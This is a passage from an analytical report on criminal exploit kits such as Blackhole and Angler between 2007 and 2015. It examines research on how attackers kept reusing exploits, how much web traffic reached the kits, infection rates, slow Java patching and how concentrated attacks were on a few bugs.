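To compare the market with actual attacks, Allodi checked whether Symantec had reported mass attacks on the bugs behind the 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year. It had for 66 of them. Symantec was more likely to have reported mass attacks when an exploit's package drew more replies on the forum, and less likely when the package was expensive. Taking his estimates at face value, doubling the replies roughly doubled the odds, and doubling the price roughly halved them.

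The price result is consistent with cheap tools reaching more attackers. But the comparison depends on only 12 exploits without reported attacks, and a few careful buyers may have used some of those without Symantec detecting it. The replies could also result from an exploit's success, because people keep discussing a product that works. Allodi says the study can't establish cause.

### Why attackers kept using old exploits

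If exploits were on sale for a few thousand dollars, attackers could have replaced theirs far more often than they did. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that they usually had no reason to. Writing a reliable exploit takes a lot of work, while keeping an old one in use takes little, mostly changing its disguise. An attacker should therefore keep the old exploit until patching has removed enough victims to make a new one worth its price.

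In their model the number of vulnerable machines shrinks at a steady percentage rate p as people patch. A new exploit costs K, each infected machine earns v, and the new exploit opens up M machines that the old one couldn't reach. Attackers value money less the later it arrives, at a discount rate d. The best time to bring in the new exploit is

T = (1/d) × ln[K/v − M × d/(p + d)]

K/v is the number of infections needed to pay for the new exploit. The wait gets longer as that number rises and shorter as M rises. A second bug in the same version of the same program gives the attacker no new machines to infect, so M is zero and the attacker has the least reason to add an exploit for it. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one exploit per software version, prefer bugs that are easy to exploit, and replace exploits slowly.

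The researchers tested this on Symantec's data from more than a million computers. They built about 2.3 million records of successive attacks, noting whether the later attack used the same bug. Repeat attacks on the same bug were the most common kind for every category of software. An attack on a different bug became more likely than a repeat only after about 800 days, and at 1,000 days around 20 percent of machines were still receiving the old attack.

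Attackers used two bugs in Internet Explorer 7 heavily, which still fits the model behind the one-exploit rule. The two exploits had nearly identical code, so the second took almost no effort to write. Results for server software were mixed, with attacks on a second bug in the same version about as common as attacks on a new version.

*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier and simpler version of the work, predicted that attackers would replace exploits faster for software that people patch faster. The median delay before an attack on a new bug matches this prediction. It was 117 days for servers, 214 for Internet Explorer and 454 for plugins, which people rarely updated. In the 2021 formula, however, a higher patching rate lengthens the wait if everything else is equal, because the new exploit would also lose its victims quickly. The general idea that attackers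 reuse what works has better support than the exact equation.

A more basic problem is that the data can't link attacks to particular attackers. An attack on a three-year-old bug might come from someone who had weighed the cost of a new exploit, or from someone running a free, leaked copy of an old kit. Symantec could also count only the attacks it recognised, which probably skews the data towards old exploits. Allodi and colleagues raise two other explanations: few people had the skill to write exploits, or buyers had trouble finding suppliers. They doubt the first, since several sellers competed on the underground markets. Either would mean old exploits were replaced just as slowly, even if attackers weren't averse to work.

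Paunch's behaviour fits the model fairly well. He told Krebs that he meant to add the leaked Java exploit to Blackhole, and he seems to have done so within days, as expected when K is close to zero. The exploit-buying budgets fit less easily, because Blackhole's old exploits were still working. But a kit author earns from every customer's infections, so he can justify spending much more on a new exploit than any one customer could. Work aversion therefore describes the customers better than it describes the people at the top of the trade.

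It may also describe 2009 to 2012, the years the attack data covers, better than later years. Recorded Future's ranking showed that by 2016 kits could replace all their leading bugs within a year, which is hard to reconcile with attackers taking two years to switch to new ones.

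## How much web traffic reached exploit kits

An exploit kit's control panel showed its operator the number of visitors, but researchers had to estimate it from other data. Google counted malicious pages, university researchers studied internet providers' records of the domains people looked up, and antivirus companies counted the attacks their products recognised.

### Malicious pages in Google's index

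The first large count came before Blackhole and covered drive-by downloads of every kind. From January to October 2007, Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues searched Google's stored copy of the web, which held billions of pages, for *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (2008). Opening every page in a real browser was impractical, so a program first scored each page for signs of tampering, such as disguised JavaScript or a frame that loaded content from a known malware site. It processed about a billion pages a day and selected roughly one in a thousand to open in a browser.

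In the second stage, a simulated PC opened the page in an unpatched copy of Internet Explorer and ran for about two minutes. The researchers called a page malicious if the visit changed the machine (for example, by starting new programs) and at least one antivirus product flagged something the browser had received. They also tested random pages and pages that users had reported.

They tested 66.5 million URLs this way and found 3.4 million malicious ones, on 181,699 sites. Those sites got their malware from only 9,340 other sites. About 5 percent of the tested URLs were malicious, but the share for the whole web must have been far lower, because the first stage selected pages that already looked suspicious.

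The total of 3.4 million is probably too low. At the threshold the researchers chose, the first stage caught only about 60 percent of malicious pages. They also left out almost 3.4 million more URLs that changed the machine but whose downloads no antivirus product recognised. But the test browser had no patches, so some of the pages they counted would have been harmless to a visitor with an up-to-date PC.

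A count of pages is a poor measure of exposure, since many of the pages may have had hardly any visitors. Provos and colleagues therefore also checked Google's search results and found that about 1.3 percent of searches returned at least one malicious URL. Virus Bulletin's *Over 1 per cent of search results include malicious sites* (2008) noted that the share had quadrupled in nine months, although Google's improved detection of malicious pages could explain some of the rise. People click on only a few results, so the share of searches that led to an attack must have been well below 1.3 percent.

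Even popular sites could be malicious. Among the million URLs that appeared most often in search results, about 6,000 belonged to sites that were malicious at some point in the study, and the most popular of these ranked 1,588th. Avoiding disreputable sites didn't help much, because most malicious pages were on ordinary subjects. Adult pages were the riskiest category in a random sample, at about 0.24 percent malicious compared with as little as 0.018 percent in other categories, but there were far more ordinary pages.

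The risk probably varied a lot by country. China had 64 percent of the sites where attacks began and 67 percent of those that supplied the malware.

To measure the role of adverts, the researchers reconstructed the chain of addresses behind each attack and checked it against a list of 2,000 advertising networks. On average, only 2 percent of the malicious sites had delivered malware through an advert. When the researchers weighted sites by how often they appeared in search results, the figure was 12 percent, because adverts run on popular sites.

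One of these chains started on a Dutch radio station's website, which showed a banner from a German advertising site. The banner sent the browser to an advertiser in the US, then to two more in the Netherlands, and finally to an exploit site in Austria. Each company had passed the ad space on to the next, and the first ones probably didn't know where it ended up. Half of the malicious advert chains had more than six redirects.

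Attacks through adverts came in short bursts because removing one advert could clean up thousands of sites at once, whereas the owner of each hacked site had to repair it separately. SecurityWeek described a later study that examined more than 600,000 adverts on 40,000 websites and found that about 1 percent were involved in suspicious or malicious activity. This is a share of adverts rather than sites, so we can't use it to tell whether the problem had grown since 2007.

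### Six malware feeds and 77,353 URLs

In 2012, Grier and colleagues studied how many of these attacks came from exploit kits. They obtained data from Google Safe Browsing, which gives browsers a list of dangerous pages to warn users about. The data included 77,353 URLs where attacks began, on 16,302 domains, and 4,967 different malware files that those attacks had installed. The researchers collected another 5,341 files by repeatedly visiting Blackhole and Phoenix servers that volunteers had reported, bringing the total to 10,308.

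Four more feeds covered other ways of spreading malware: 2,619 files from pay-per-install services, 2,817 email attachments, 17,182 downloads of pirated software, and 28,300 programs that the security company Arbor had collected from network traffic and elsewhere. The researchers ran samples from the feeds on isolated Windows XP machines, grouped them by behaviour, and had analysts identify the groups.

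The researchers recognised kits by the format of their web addresses. Blackhole accounted for 28 percent of the initial domains (mostly hacked sites) and 29 percent of the attack domains they led to. Incognito came second, with 10 percent of the initial domains and 13 percent of the attack domains.

In their table, Grier and colleagues attribute about 47 percent of initial domains to nine exploit kits. The raw counts give 51 percent, because the paper rounded each kit's share down before adding them. Another 49 percent led straight to a malware program, with nothing in the address to show which kit, if any, was responsible. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's summary, which attributes 92 percent of the malicious URLs to the nine kits.

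The mistake seems to have come from an earlier passage, where the researchers say that ten groups of addresses covered 92 percent of URLs. The tenth group is apparently those direct links to programs. The summary leaves that group out but keeps the 92 percent. It is safer to say that kits were behind at least half of the domains. The true share could be much higher, since a kit could have been behind any of the direct links.

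These data also depend on what Google had found. A kit that hid from Google's test browsers would be missing from the table, so the shares may be too high for kits that were bad at hiding.

### Estimating visits from DNS records

To see how many visits these domains received, Grier and colleagues used 3.58 terabytes of records from the domain name system (DNS), which turns domain names into internet addresses. The records ran from 1 March to 20 April 2012 and averaged 726 million lookups a day, three quarters of them from one American home internet provider.

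An internet provider stores each DNS answer for a set time and reuses it for other customers, and the records omit those repeat requests. On a busy site, this hides most of the visits. The researchers corrected for it by assuming that visits arrive at random, at a steady average rate. Under that assumption, the average wait between a stored answer expiring and the next recorded lookup is the same as the average gap between visits. If the records contain D such waits, of lengths w₁ to w_D, the estimated rate of visits is

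λ = D / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_D)

Suppose a provider stores an answer for five minutes and the records show a lookup every eight minutes. On average, the next visit comes three minutes after the stored answer expires, so the site is getting about 20 visits an hour, although the records show only 7.5 lookups. Real traffic is less regular than this, and the researchers warn that their estimates are better for ranking domains than for counting visits.

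The median hacked site had only 30 lookups a day. The most visited 1 percent, about 160 sites, each had more than 22,548, about a quarter of the figure for google.com in the same records. A few of these sites could therefore expose more people than thousands of the others combined. Not every visitor was attacked, though, because the attacker might control only some of a site's pages.

The attack domains themselves received an estimated 47,250 lookups over about two months, which is fewer than a thousand a day, or very roughly one in every million lookups in the records. The share of page visits that led to an attack was probably higher, because a single page can trigger dozens of lookups and the researchers could only search the records for domains they already knew about. Still, the figure suggests that people were rarely sent to a kit on any given day, and kits did so much damage because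 people load a great many pages.

### What the attacks installed

Grier and colleagues identified 32 malware families in the drive-by feeds and only six in the email attachments. The drive-by feeds contained more files, which would tend to produce more families, but the pay-per-install feed had slightly fewer files than the email feed and still contained 19 families. Most of the malware in the attachments was left over from worms that were almost nine years old and that no one controlled anymore. Attackers still used email to spread current malware, but by sending links to exploit kits, and the study counted those attacks as drive-by downloads.

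Which malware was most common depends on whether one counts files or visits. The Emit family made up 12 percent of the drive-by files but received only 1.8 percent of the visits, while ZeroAccess made up 5 percent of the files and received 35 percent. A family could have many files only because its owner often repackaged the same program to get past antivirus software.

Adding up the researchers' visit estimates for individual families gives the following mix:

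| Type of payload | How it made money | Share of visits to attack domains |
|---|---|---|
| Dropper | Installed other people's malware for a fee | 51.0% |
| Information stealer | Collected passwords, bank details and documents | 21.2% |
| Fake antivirus | Charged the victim to remove infections that didn't exist | 14.0% |
| Browser hijacker | Redirected the victim's searches and browsing | 7.7% |
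| Adware and denial-of-service programs | Showed adverts or attacked websites | 3.7% |

So about half of the visits were to domains that installed droppers, which makes it hard to tell what the machines were eventually used for. The list includes no spam programs, for example, but a dropper could have installed one later.

Most customers seem to have distributed only one malware family, since 77 percent of the attack domains that ran a kit served a single family. Blackhole as a whole installed more kinds of malware than any other kit, as one would expect from a product with many separate customers. By contrast, 92 percent of the domains leading to Incognito delivered the same password stealer, SpyEye.

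### How long attack domains and servers lasted

Half of the attack domains were active for less than 2.5 hours, counting from the first successful lookup to the last. The hacked sites that sent them visitors were active for a median of 44 days, in records that covered less than two months. An operator could therefore keep the same hacked sites and point them at new attack domains, and 43 percent of the initial domains led to more than one attack domain.

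Google Safe Browsing had directly listed only 22 percent of the attack domains. The median listed domain received visitors for 17 hours before Google flagged it and for another 11 hours afterward. The later visitors presumably had browsers that didn't use the list or hadn't updated it.

Most attack domains had disappeared long before 17 hours, so that figure can't be the delay for a typical one. The listed domains were unusually long-lived, with a median lifetime of two days. Google found the remaining 78 percent only by following hacked sites and intermediate pages it already knew about. This was also the most promising way to protect people, because a warning on the hacked site works no matter which attack domain comes next. It would have worked less well against Angler, whose referring sites were short-lived.

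In *Driving in the Cloud*, Nappa, Rafique and Caballero tracked the servers behind the domains. Over 11 months starting in March 2012, they followed 488 exploit servers and tried to download malware from each about once an hour. The median server lasted 16 hours. Sixty percent were gone within a day, but 10 percent survived more than a week and a few survived up to two and a half months.

They explain the gap between 16 hours and 2.5 hours by noting that several domains could point to the same server over time, so an operator who lost a domain could register another and keep the server. This surely explains part of the gap, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. Nappa and colleagues saw only 596 domains for their 488 servers, or about 1.2 each, whereas a server would need about six domains in succession to last 16 hours at 2.5 hours per domain.

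The samples also differed. Grier and colleagues could see a domain only while customers of certain internet providers were looking it up, so they would have missed any time it was used to attack people elsewhere. Nappa and colleagues found most of the servers they studied on public lists, and a server that lasted an hour was unlikely to appear on one.

Many operations lasted longer than any one of their servers. Nappa and colleagues grouped servers that shared a domain, a malware file, a program icon or part of a web address, assuming that the same people ran them. Two thirds of the groups had only one server. The others lasted a median of 5.5 days and used 6.2 servers on average, but typically ran only one at a time, so their operators were replacing servers as they went down. The researchers had no independent record of who ran each server to check the groups against, but the method put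 all 21 Phoenix servers in one group without using any information about the kit.

At least 60 percent of the servers were at cloud hosting companies, which mostly rented out virtual machines. Prices started at about $10 a month and some companies billed by the day, so losing a server could cost an operator less than a dollar. Malware owners were also repackaging each malware family an average of 5.4 times a day, up from 0.1 times in August 2010.

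Getting a server shut down took much more effort than renting one. Nappa and colleagues reported 19 servers that had each been running for at least a day to their internet providers, and included a recording of the server attacking a test machine. Twelve of the reports got no reply.

One provider disconnected the server immediately. Another sent an automatic message saying it couldn't respond to every report, and the server stayed up for four more days. A third told the researchers to contact its customer, the hosting company, and to come back if nothing had happened after five days. The hosting company eventually refused to act unless the researchers gave their real names, which they wouldn't do. The server was disconnected only after the provider put pressure on the hosting company.

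On average, the servers lasted another 4.3 days after the report, with 3.0 days where the provider replied and 5.1 where it didn't. The difference doesn't show that the reports worked, because a provider that answers its email may also be better at finding criminals on its own, and the researchers had no comparison group of similar, unreported servers.

### Blackhole's published market shares

Everyone who measured exploit kits in 2012 found that Blackhole was the biggest, but their estimates of its size varied widely. One figure in circulation, 91 percent, was its share of the web threats detected by a single antivirus company, AVG. AVG (2012) also published two much lower figures for the second quarter of the year, and its *Blackhole Exploit Toolkit 2.0 and Mobile Banking Malware are top Trends* (2012) updated both for the third.

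Figures from the security company Sophos are close to those of Grier and colleagues. *Sophos's 2013 threat report points to US as Blackhole capital* (MajorGeeks) reports a Sophos figure for the winter of 2011 to 2012, and SecurityWeek reports one for 2012. The highest figure comes from M86, another security company, in a news report that Vulners (2012) copied. *Exploit Kit Distribution in the Wild* (Karmina, 2013) reports the exploit kit shares that F-Secure, a Finnish antivirus company, recorded.

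| Source | Period | Blackhole's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| M86, via Vulners | July–December 2011 | 95% | Malicious URLs |
| Sophos, via MajorGeeks | October 2011–March 2012 | Almost 30% | Detected threats, including redirects to Blackhole |
| Grier and colleagues | Spring 2012 | 28–29% | Domains involved in drive-by downloads |
| AVG | April–June 2012 | 75.1% | Exploit kits |
| AVG | April–June 2012 | 51.07% | All malware |
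| AVG | July–September 2012 | Almost 76% | Exploit kits |
| AVG | July–September 2012 | 63% | All malware |
| Sophos, via SecurityWeek | 2012 | 27% | Exploit sites and redirects |
| Karmina | March 2013 | 27% | Exploit-kit "coverage" |

Much of the disagreement comes from using different denominators. In Grier and colleagues' data, Blackhole accounted for 4,828 initial domains, which is 29 percent of all the domains in their table but 57 percent of the 8,504 that led to a recognisable kit.

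Different denominators don't explain all the differences between the estimates. AVG and F-Secure both reported Blackhole's share among exploit kits, about six months apart, but AVG's figure was 76 percent and F-Secure's was 27 percent. Blackhole was still the leading kit in March 2013, so a real fall of that size seems unlikely. The two companies had different customers in different countries, and a product that recognised Blackhole easily and its rivals poorly would have exaggerated Blackhole's share. If a kit changed its disguise and became harder to detect, it would also have appeared to lose customers.

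Other companies reported counts of attacks or computers rather than shares. Microsoft counted the computers on which its products had detected exploits, and Blackhole was the most commonly detected exploit family in the first half of 2012. AVG (2011) reported that during one week of February 2011, Blackhole attacks rose from a few hundred a day to 800,000 in a single day. The rise could reflect one very large campaign, or AVG's software starting to detect attacks it had previously missed. AVG's figures count attacks, not infections, and one person could account for several attacks.

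### Completed infections

None of these studies counted infected machines. Google's test PCs had no patches, so the results show which pages could infect a visitor but not how many visitors were infected. Nappa and colleagues downloaded the malware themselves and could not see the servers' real victims. Antivirus companies mostly saw attacks their own products had recognised, which were the attacks most likely to fail. People without antivirus software, who were more likely to be infected, were also less likely to be included in anyone's figures.

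Grier and colleagues considered estimating infections from the domains that malware contacted after installation. They gave up on this because much of the malware tested its connection by contacting legitimate sites, or received commands from hacked sites that also had ordinary visitors. They also couldn't count each lookup of an attack domain as a separate victim, since the same person might look up a domain several times and be attacked only once.

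Grier and colleagues cite screenshots of Blackhole's control panel that showed success rates of 9 to 14 percent. If those rates applied to all 47,250 lookups of attack domains, roughly 4,300 to 6,600 machines on the networks they observed would have been infected in two months. The real number could easily be several times higher or lower, because Google hadn't found every attack domain, many of the domains may not have been running Blackhole, and the success rates come from a few panels whose operators may have had unusually good or bad traffic.

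## Why patched Java bugs kept working

The success rates of 9 to 14 percent on Blackhole's panels were typical for an exploit kit. Jones reported rates of up to 80 percent for some individual Java exploits, and noted that Oracle had patched the bugs they used before any kit attacked those bugs. A kit's success therefore depended mainly on how many of its visitors had an outdated version of Java.

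### Overall rates and rates per exploit

The success rate of a single exploit has a smaller denominator than the kit's infection rate, because it covers only the visitors on whom the kit tried that exploit. If a kit infects each visitor at most once, its overall rate is

R = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + …

where a₁ is the share of visitors on whom it tries the first exploit, p₁ is that exploit's success rate, and so on.

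Suppose a kit attacks 1,000 visitors. It tries a new Java exploit on 100 of them and infects 80, and tries an old Adobe Reader exploit on 300 others and infects 39. The success rates are 80 percent for Java and 13 percent for Reader, but the kit infects only 11.9 percent of all visitors. Java also accounts for 67 percent of the infections, which is easy to mistake for its success rate.

Published figures include all three kinds. *Java Exploits are the Most Reliable Vulns* (Kerner, 2012) reported Jones's comparison of Java with older bugs in other software. Dark Reading quoted the security company Seculert, which put the usual infection rate of a good kit at around 10 percent. The security company Webroot described a kit with only two exploits, both for Java. *Exploit Kit Statistics* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2013) discussed a captured panel that showed a 19.61 percent infection rate for Windows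 XP machines, three times the rate for Windows 7. The blog post *Exploit Kit Intelligence* (djtechnocrat, 2011) relayed results from a single Blackhole panel soon after the kit gained a new Java exploit.

| Source | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Grier and colleagues | Visitors infected, Blackhole panels | 9–14% |
| Webroot | Visitors infected, kit with two Java exploits | 9.5% |
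| Krebs on Security | Visitors infected, one Blackhole panel, August 2012 | 21% |
| Dark Reading | Visitors infected, Blackhole, August 2012 | Up to 25% |
| Kerner | Success of older exploits for other software | About 13% |
| Shostack + Friends Blog | Success of individual exploits, one panel | 1.85% (a Microsoft bug) to 35% (Java) |
| Jones | Success of Java exploits | Up to 80% |
| Dark Reading | Success of Java exploits, Blackhole | 75–99% |
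| djtechnocrat | One Java exploit's share of infections, one Blackhole panel | Over 83% |

Some of the highest success rates may be shares of infections. Seculert's range of 75 to 99 percent resembles the 83 percent on djtechnocrat's panel, which was a share of infections. The rate for Webroot's kit also raises doubts. The kit had only Java exploits, so if these worked 80 percent of the time, it must have tried them on only 12 percent of its visitors. Jones doesn't give the counts behind his figure, so it's hard to tell. Java was still well ahead on the panel with the lowest rates, where its best exploit worked 35 percent of the time.

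### The zero-day of August 2012

For a few days at the end of August 2012, no patch existed for the leaked Java exploit that Paunch added to Blackhole. The exploit combined two previously unknown flaws. An analyst at Immunity said the underlying bug had been in Java since July 2011. Krebs on Security cited growing evidence that spies had used the exploit before it leaked.

The panel with the 21 percent infection rate dates from that week. Krebs got it from Seculert, which was also the source of Dark Reading's figure of up to 25 percent, so the two reports aren't independent. If the normal rate was about 10 percent, roughly half the infections on that panel would have happened without the new exploit. Judging by this one panel, the old exploits for patched bugs gave an operator about as many infections as a zero-day that Blackhole's author valued at $100,000.

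The zero-day worked only on Java 7, the newer version. Secunia, a company whose software checked PCs for missing updates, found Java 7 on 34.2 percent of machines and Java 6 on 56.4 percent in a random sample of 10,000 users. The exploit could have worked on at most about a third of the machines in that sample. The share was probably lower among Blackhole's visitors, since people who install a program to check for updates are more likely than most to have the latest Java.

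Krebs concluded that the bug might expose more than a billion devices, based on Secunia's percentage and Oracle's claim that 3 billion devices ran Java. But one of his readers pointed out that many of those devices weren't PCs. Applying the same percentage to the 850 million PCs in the FTC's complaint gives about 290 million.

Oracle normally released Java security updates every four months, and the next was due in October, but it released a fix early, on 30 August. *Java under attack*, a study by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, found that attacks on the bug dipped slightly in October but were rising again by late November, almost three months after the fix.

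### How slowly people updated Java

Attackers had been relying on old Java bugs for years. According to InfoQ (2010), the three Java bugs they were attacking most in October 2010 had all been patched by March of that year, one of them in April 2009.

The best data on how fast people updated Java come from the security company Rapid7, which studied 28 million internet users. In the first month after a typical Java update, fewer than 10 percent of users installed it. About 20 percent had it after two months and just over 30 percent after three. The highest three-month figure in 2011 was 38 percent. Oracle fixed a serious bug on 15 February 2012, and by late March Blackhole had an exploit for it. Rapid7 estimated that 60 to 80 percent of computers running Java were vulnerable to that exploit (Krebs on Security, 2012).

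By either figure, most machines with Java were open to attack, but the two figures are not quite consistent. If only about 10 percent of people had installed the February fix, as Rapid7 thought likely, about 90 percent of machines should have been vulnerable, not 60 to 80 percent. The lower range looks more like the share still vulnerable two or three months after an update.

Java was on about three quarters of PCs, so even if only 60 percent of those copies were unpatched, an exploit that worked on all of them should have infected around 45 percent of visitors, not the 10 percent the panels recorded. Antivirus software must have blocked some attacks, and some visitors were crawlers or researchers. Other people had Java installed but switched off in the browser, and one of Krebs's readers noted that recent versions of Chrome asked before running it. Rapid7's users may also have been slower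 to update than most. It isn't clear how much each of these mattered.

Much of the delay came from Java's updater. By default it checked for a new version once a month, on the 14th, according to Krebs on Security's *Java* (2010), and it often failed to detect one. If that was still the default in 2012, a computer that checked on 14 February missed the fix by a day and didn't check again until 14 March. By then, the exploit was already in a kit or about to be added to one.

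eWeek added that updates weren't automatic by default and that the process often left older, vulnerable versions on the machine. One of Krebs's readers listed what was on his own PC in August 2012: Java 7 Update 6, Java 6 Update 33, and a copy of Java 6 Update 1 that he had installed in 2008. He was interested enough in security to be commenting on the article, so many less interested people probably had similar leftovers.

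Some people had reasons not to update. Another reader explained that businesses had programs that needed a particular version of Java. Updates also tended to turn Java back on in the browser, so people who had turned it off might have to do so again each time.

Updating seems to have become faster by the summer of 2013. Kaspersky checked the Java versions of 26.82 million customers and found that 42.5 percent had the newest one about six weeks after its release in June. More than half were still using an old version, including 15 percent with the one from April and about 5 percent with the one from March. In late June, more than 6 million customers had still been using the March version, nearly twice as many as had the April one. Kaspersky suggests that news coverage of Java's problems that spring may have prompted people to update. Its customers may have been more careful than the general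 public, since they had antivirus software and had agreed to share data with its maker.

### Fourteen million detected attacks

Java became the main target during this period. It accounted for 25 percent of the exploit attacks that Kaspersky recorded in 2011 and 50 percent in 2012 (*Oracle Java surpasses Adobe Reader as the most frequently exploited software*, 2012). The security company NTT found that eight of the ten bugs that kits targeted most in 2013 were in Java. By 2015, all ten were in Flash (The Register, *Exploit kit writers turn away from Java, go all-in on Adobe Flash*, 2016).

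Kaspersky's Java study covered September 2012 to August 2013 and used data from more than 40 million users who had some version of Java. Kaspersky products detected 14.1 million attacks with Java exploits, 33.3 percent more than in the previous 12 months. Attacks rose from 5.59 million in the first six months to 8.54 million in the last six. Researchers also reported 161 Java vulnerabilities, up from 51 a year earlier.

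The report gives two totals for the number of users attacked, 3.57 million and 3.75 million. Someone may have swapped two digits, or the larger number may be the sum of the two half-year totals (about 1.7 million and 2.06 million), which would count anyone attacked in both halves twice.

These are detections by a security product, not infections, and some of the machines would have been safe without the product because their owners had updated Java. Kaspersky ignored this when it estimated that the blocked attacks had cost criminals at least $1.4 million. It priced a thousand infections at $100 and assumed all 14.1 million attacks would have succeeded. If only a tenth would have succeeded, which is closer to the rates on kit panels, the loss was about $140,000.

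The attacks concentrated on very few of the 161 bugs. Exploits for the six that Kaspersky had picked out as the most dangerous made up at least 47.95 percent of all the attacks. The share could be higher, because just over two million detections matched only a general pattern of exploit behaviour, so Kaspersky couldn't tell which bugs those attacks had targeted.

One of the six bugs was the one in the newspaper reader's copy of Java in January 2013. Attacks on it kept increasing until February, despite Oracle's fix. They then fell to about 25,000 detections a month and stayed there until the study ended in August.

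The bug that attackers used most in August 2013 had become public in June 2012, and Oracle had released a patch a few days later. Fourteen months after that, 20 percent of the Java attacks Kaspersky detected still used it.

### Old kits against old software

In their second MalwareLab experiment, Allodi and colleagues tested how long a kit would keep working if its owner never updated it. They chose ten leaked kits, released between 2007 and 2011, and collected 247 versions of Firefox, Internet Explorer, Flash, Adobe Reader and Java. To imitate PCs from different times, they made 30 random combinations of software released in each of seven overlapping two-year periods between 2005 and 2013, with one or more of the programs missing from some combinations. They installed the combinations on the versions of Windows XP, Vista and 7 that people could have been using at the time, and attacked each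 PC with every kit.

The kits did about equally well against all software from 2005 to 2009, and much worse against anything newer. The copy of Eleonore was from 2011 but worked best on software from 2006 to 2008, infecting about half of those machines. Six of the kits had identical results in every period, which also suggests that kit authors copied one another.

The better kits differed in how long they lasted. Bleeding Life, from 2010, was the most successful against software from 2009 to 2011 but infected nothing newer. Crimepack and Shaman's Dream peaked lower but were the only two that still worked on software from 2010 to 2012. This is a little surprising for Shaman's Dream, which people were already discussing in 2009. Either the leaked copy was a later version or some of the bugs it used had survived into newer software.

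Eleonore's 50 percent doesn't predict what a customer would have achieved, because Allodi and colleagues tested the same number of set-ups from every period. Few real visitors to a kit in 2011 would have had only software from 2007. Sellers usually advertised infection rates of only 15 to 25 percent.

The experiment may also have underestimated how long the kits remained useful. All the software on a test PC came from the same two-year period, so no test PC had a current browser and a four-year-old copy of Java, though the data on Java updates suggest that many real PCs did. The researchers acknowledged that they had only "folk knowledge" to support the two-year rule, and that a different rule could change the results.

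### The few bugs that attackers used

A company can have thousands of known bugs in its software and can't fix them all at once. Many companies decided which to fix first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a bug from 0 to 10. *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) examined whether this was a good way to choose. It used a method from the research that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, in which medical researchers compare patients who have a disease with similar people and look for differences in their past habits. The study started with bugs that criminals had attacked, according to Symantec's records, instead of patients. The possible causes it examined were a high severity score, a published demonstration of an exploit, and a place in an exploit kit.

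In an earlier version, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), Allodi and Massacci took repeated random samples from a US government database of nearly 50,000 bugs and from a public collection of demonstration exploits. They matched these samples to the attacked bugs by the type of damage the bugs could do. From the exploit kits, they used every bug for which they had a score.

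| Where the bug appeared | Share attacked, medium or high severity | Share attacked, low severity |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit kits | 82% (76 of 93) | 20% (2 of 10) |
| Collection of demonstration exploits | 12% | 1.3% |
| US government database | 5% | 1.4% |

A bug's presence in an exploit kit was a much better guide to whether it would be attacked than its severity score. Even the low-severity bugs in kits, of which there were only ten, were attacked more often than serious bugs in general. Severity scores were especially bad at showing which bugs a company could safely ignore, since about three quarters of the bugs that nobody had attacked were rated medium or high.

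Allodi and Massacci say that fixing the more severe kit bugs reduces risk by 61 percent, compared with 43 percent for wearing a seat belt. The 61 percent is the gap between the two figures in the first row of the table, so it measures how much difference severity makes among bugs already in kits, not how many attacks a company would avoid. A bug's inclusion in a kit both predicts attacks and causes them, because once a bug is in a popular kit, hundreds of customers attack it automatically. The list is just as useful to a company deciding what to patch, provided it can find out what the kits contain soon enough. Someone at home had a simpler choice, since updating Java fixed all the leading Java bugs at once.

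Symantec's records in that study showed only whether criminals had attacked a bug, not how often. Allodi measured how often in *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, using 75.7 million attacks that Symantec's products recorded against 374 bugs between July 2009 and December 2012. In Windows, the most attacked 10 percent of bugs received 96.5 percent of the attacks. The figure was 98.3 percent for office and similar software and 91.3 percent for browsers. These percentages exclude bugs that nobody attacked, so the attacks were even more concentrated when measured across all known bugs.

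Plugins were the exception. The top 10 percent of their bugs received only 31 percent of the attacks, and the top 20 percent received 46.9 percent. Slow updating may well be the reason. If people keep old versions of a plugin for years, old exploits keep working, and attackers have less need to concentrate on the newest ones. Attacks on Java bugs disclosed before the end of 2009 were spread fairly evenly, and Allodi suggests this may be because users were slow to move from Sun's versions to Oracle's after the takeover.

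Attacks on Java bugs disclosed from 2010 onward were concentrated on a few bugs, as in other software. This is weak evidence of a change, because each of the two Java groups contained only a handful of bugs. Kaspersky's later data show the same concentration, as nine exploits for nine bugs accounted for about 81 percent of the Java attacks in its study. Oracle had released patches for all of that year's critical Java bugs before Kaspersky published its report.

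## Angler, Flash and the income from ransomware

By July 2015 Angler, the leading exploit kit, had apparently stopped using Java. Biasini and his colleagues at Talos collected data on Angler for that month from test machines they let it attack and from the records of thousands of affected users. Almost 75 percent of the exploits targeted Flash. A little over 20 percent targeted one Internet Explorer bug from 2014, about 2 percent targeted Silverlight (Microsoft's rival to Flash), and none targeted Java. The absence of Java exploits surprised the researchers, because many people still had an old version of Java.

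Users with an old copy of Flash weren't always vulnerable either. Visitors used many different browsers, but most of those who received an exploit were using Internet Explorer. This was because Angler's second most common exploit worked only in that browser, and because Chrome and Firefox had begun to isolate Flash from the rest of the computer or block outdated versions, which made Flash exploits less effective there.

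The roughly 15,000 sites that led people to Angler that month ranged from major news sites, whose adverts carried the attack, to one person's obituary in a small rural newspaper. Biasini wrote that it was impossible to know why attackers used obituaries. A few months later, Cisco (2016) called it "more than likely" that they were targeting elderly readers, who tend to keep the default browser and not to update Flash. Small newspapers' websites may also simply have been easy to hack.

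The log of a single Angler server recorded visits from more than 90,000 internet addresses in 13 hours. They came from more than 11,000 sites, or about eight per site. Talos's data also show few visits per site. Adverts probably explain much of this pattern, since one advert can appear briefly on thousands of sites. Trend Micro's *Exploit Kits 2015* (2016) linked 89 percent of Angler attacks in December 2015 to malvertising, compared with 34 percent for the rival kit Nuclear.

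Only 6 percent of Angler's exploit files had reached VirusTotal. This is limited evidence for Biasini's conclusion that antivirus products gave little protection, because VirusTotal only has the files people send it, and a product can block a file that nobody has submitted. Cisco (2015) provides a more direct example. When Angler began delivering a new copy of the CryptoWall ransomware on 24 April 2015, four of 56 antivirus products recognised it. Three and a half days later, 32 of 57 did.

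### The Hacking Team leak

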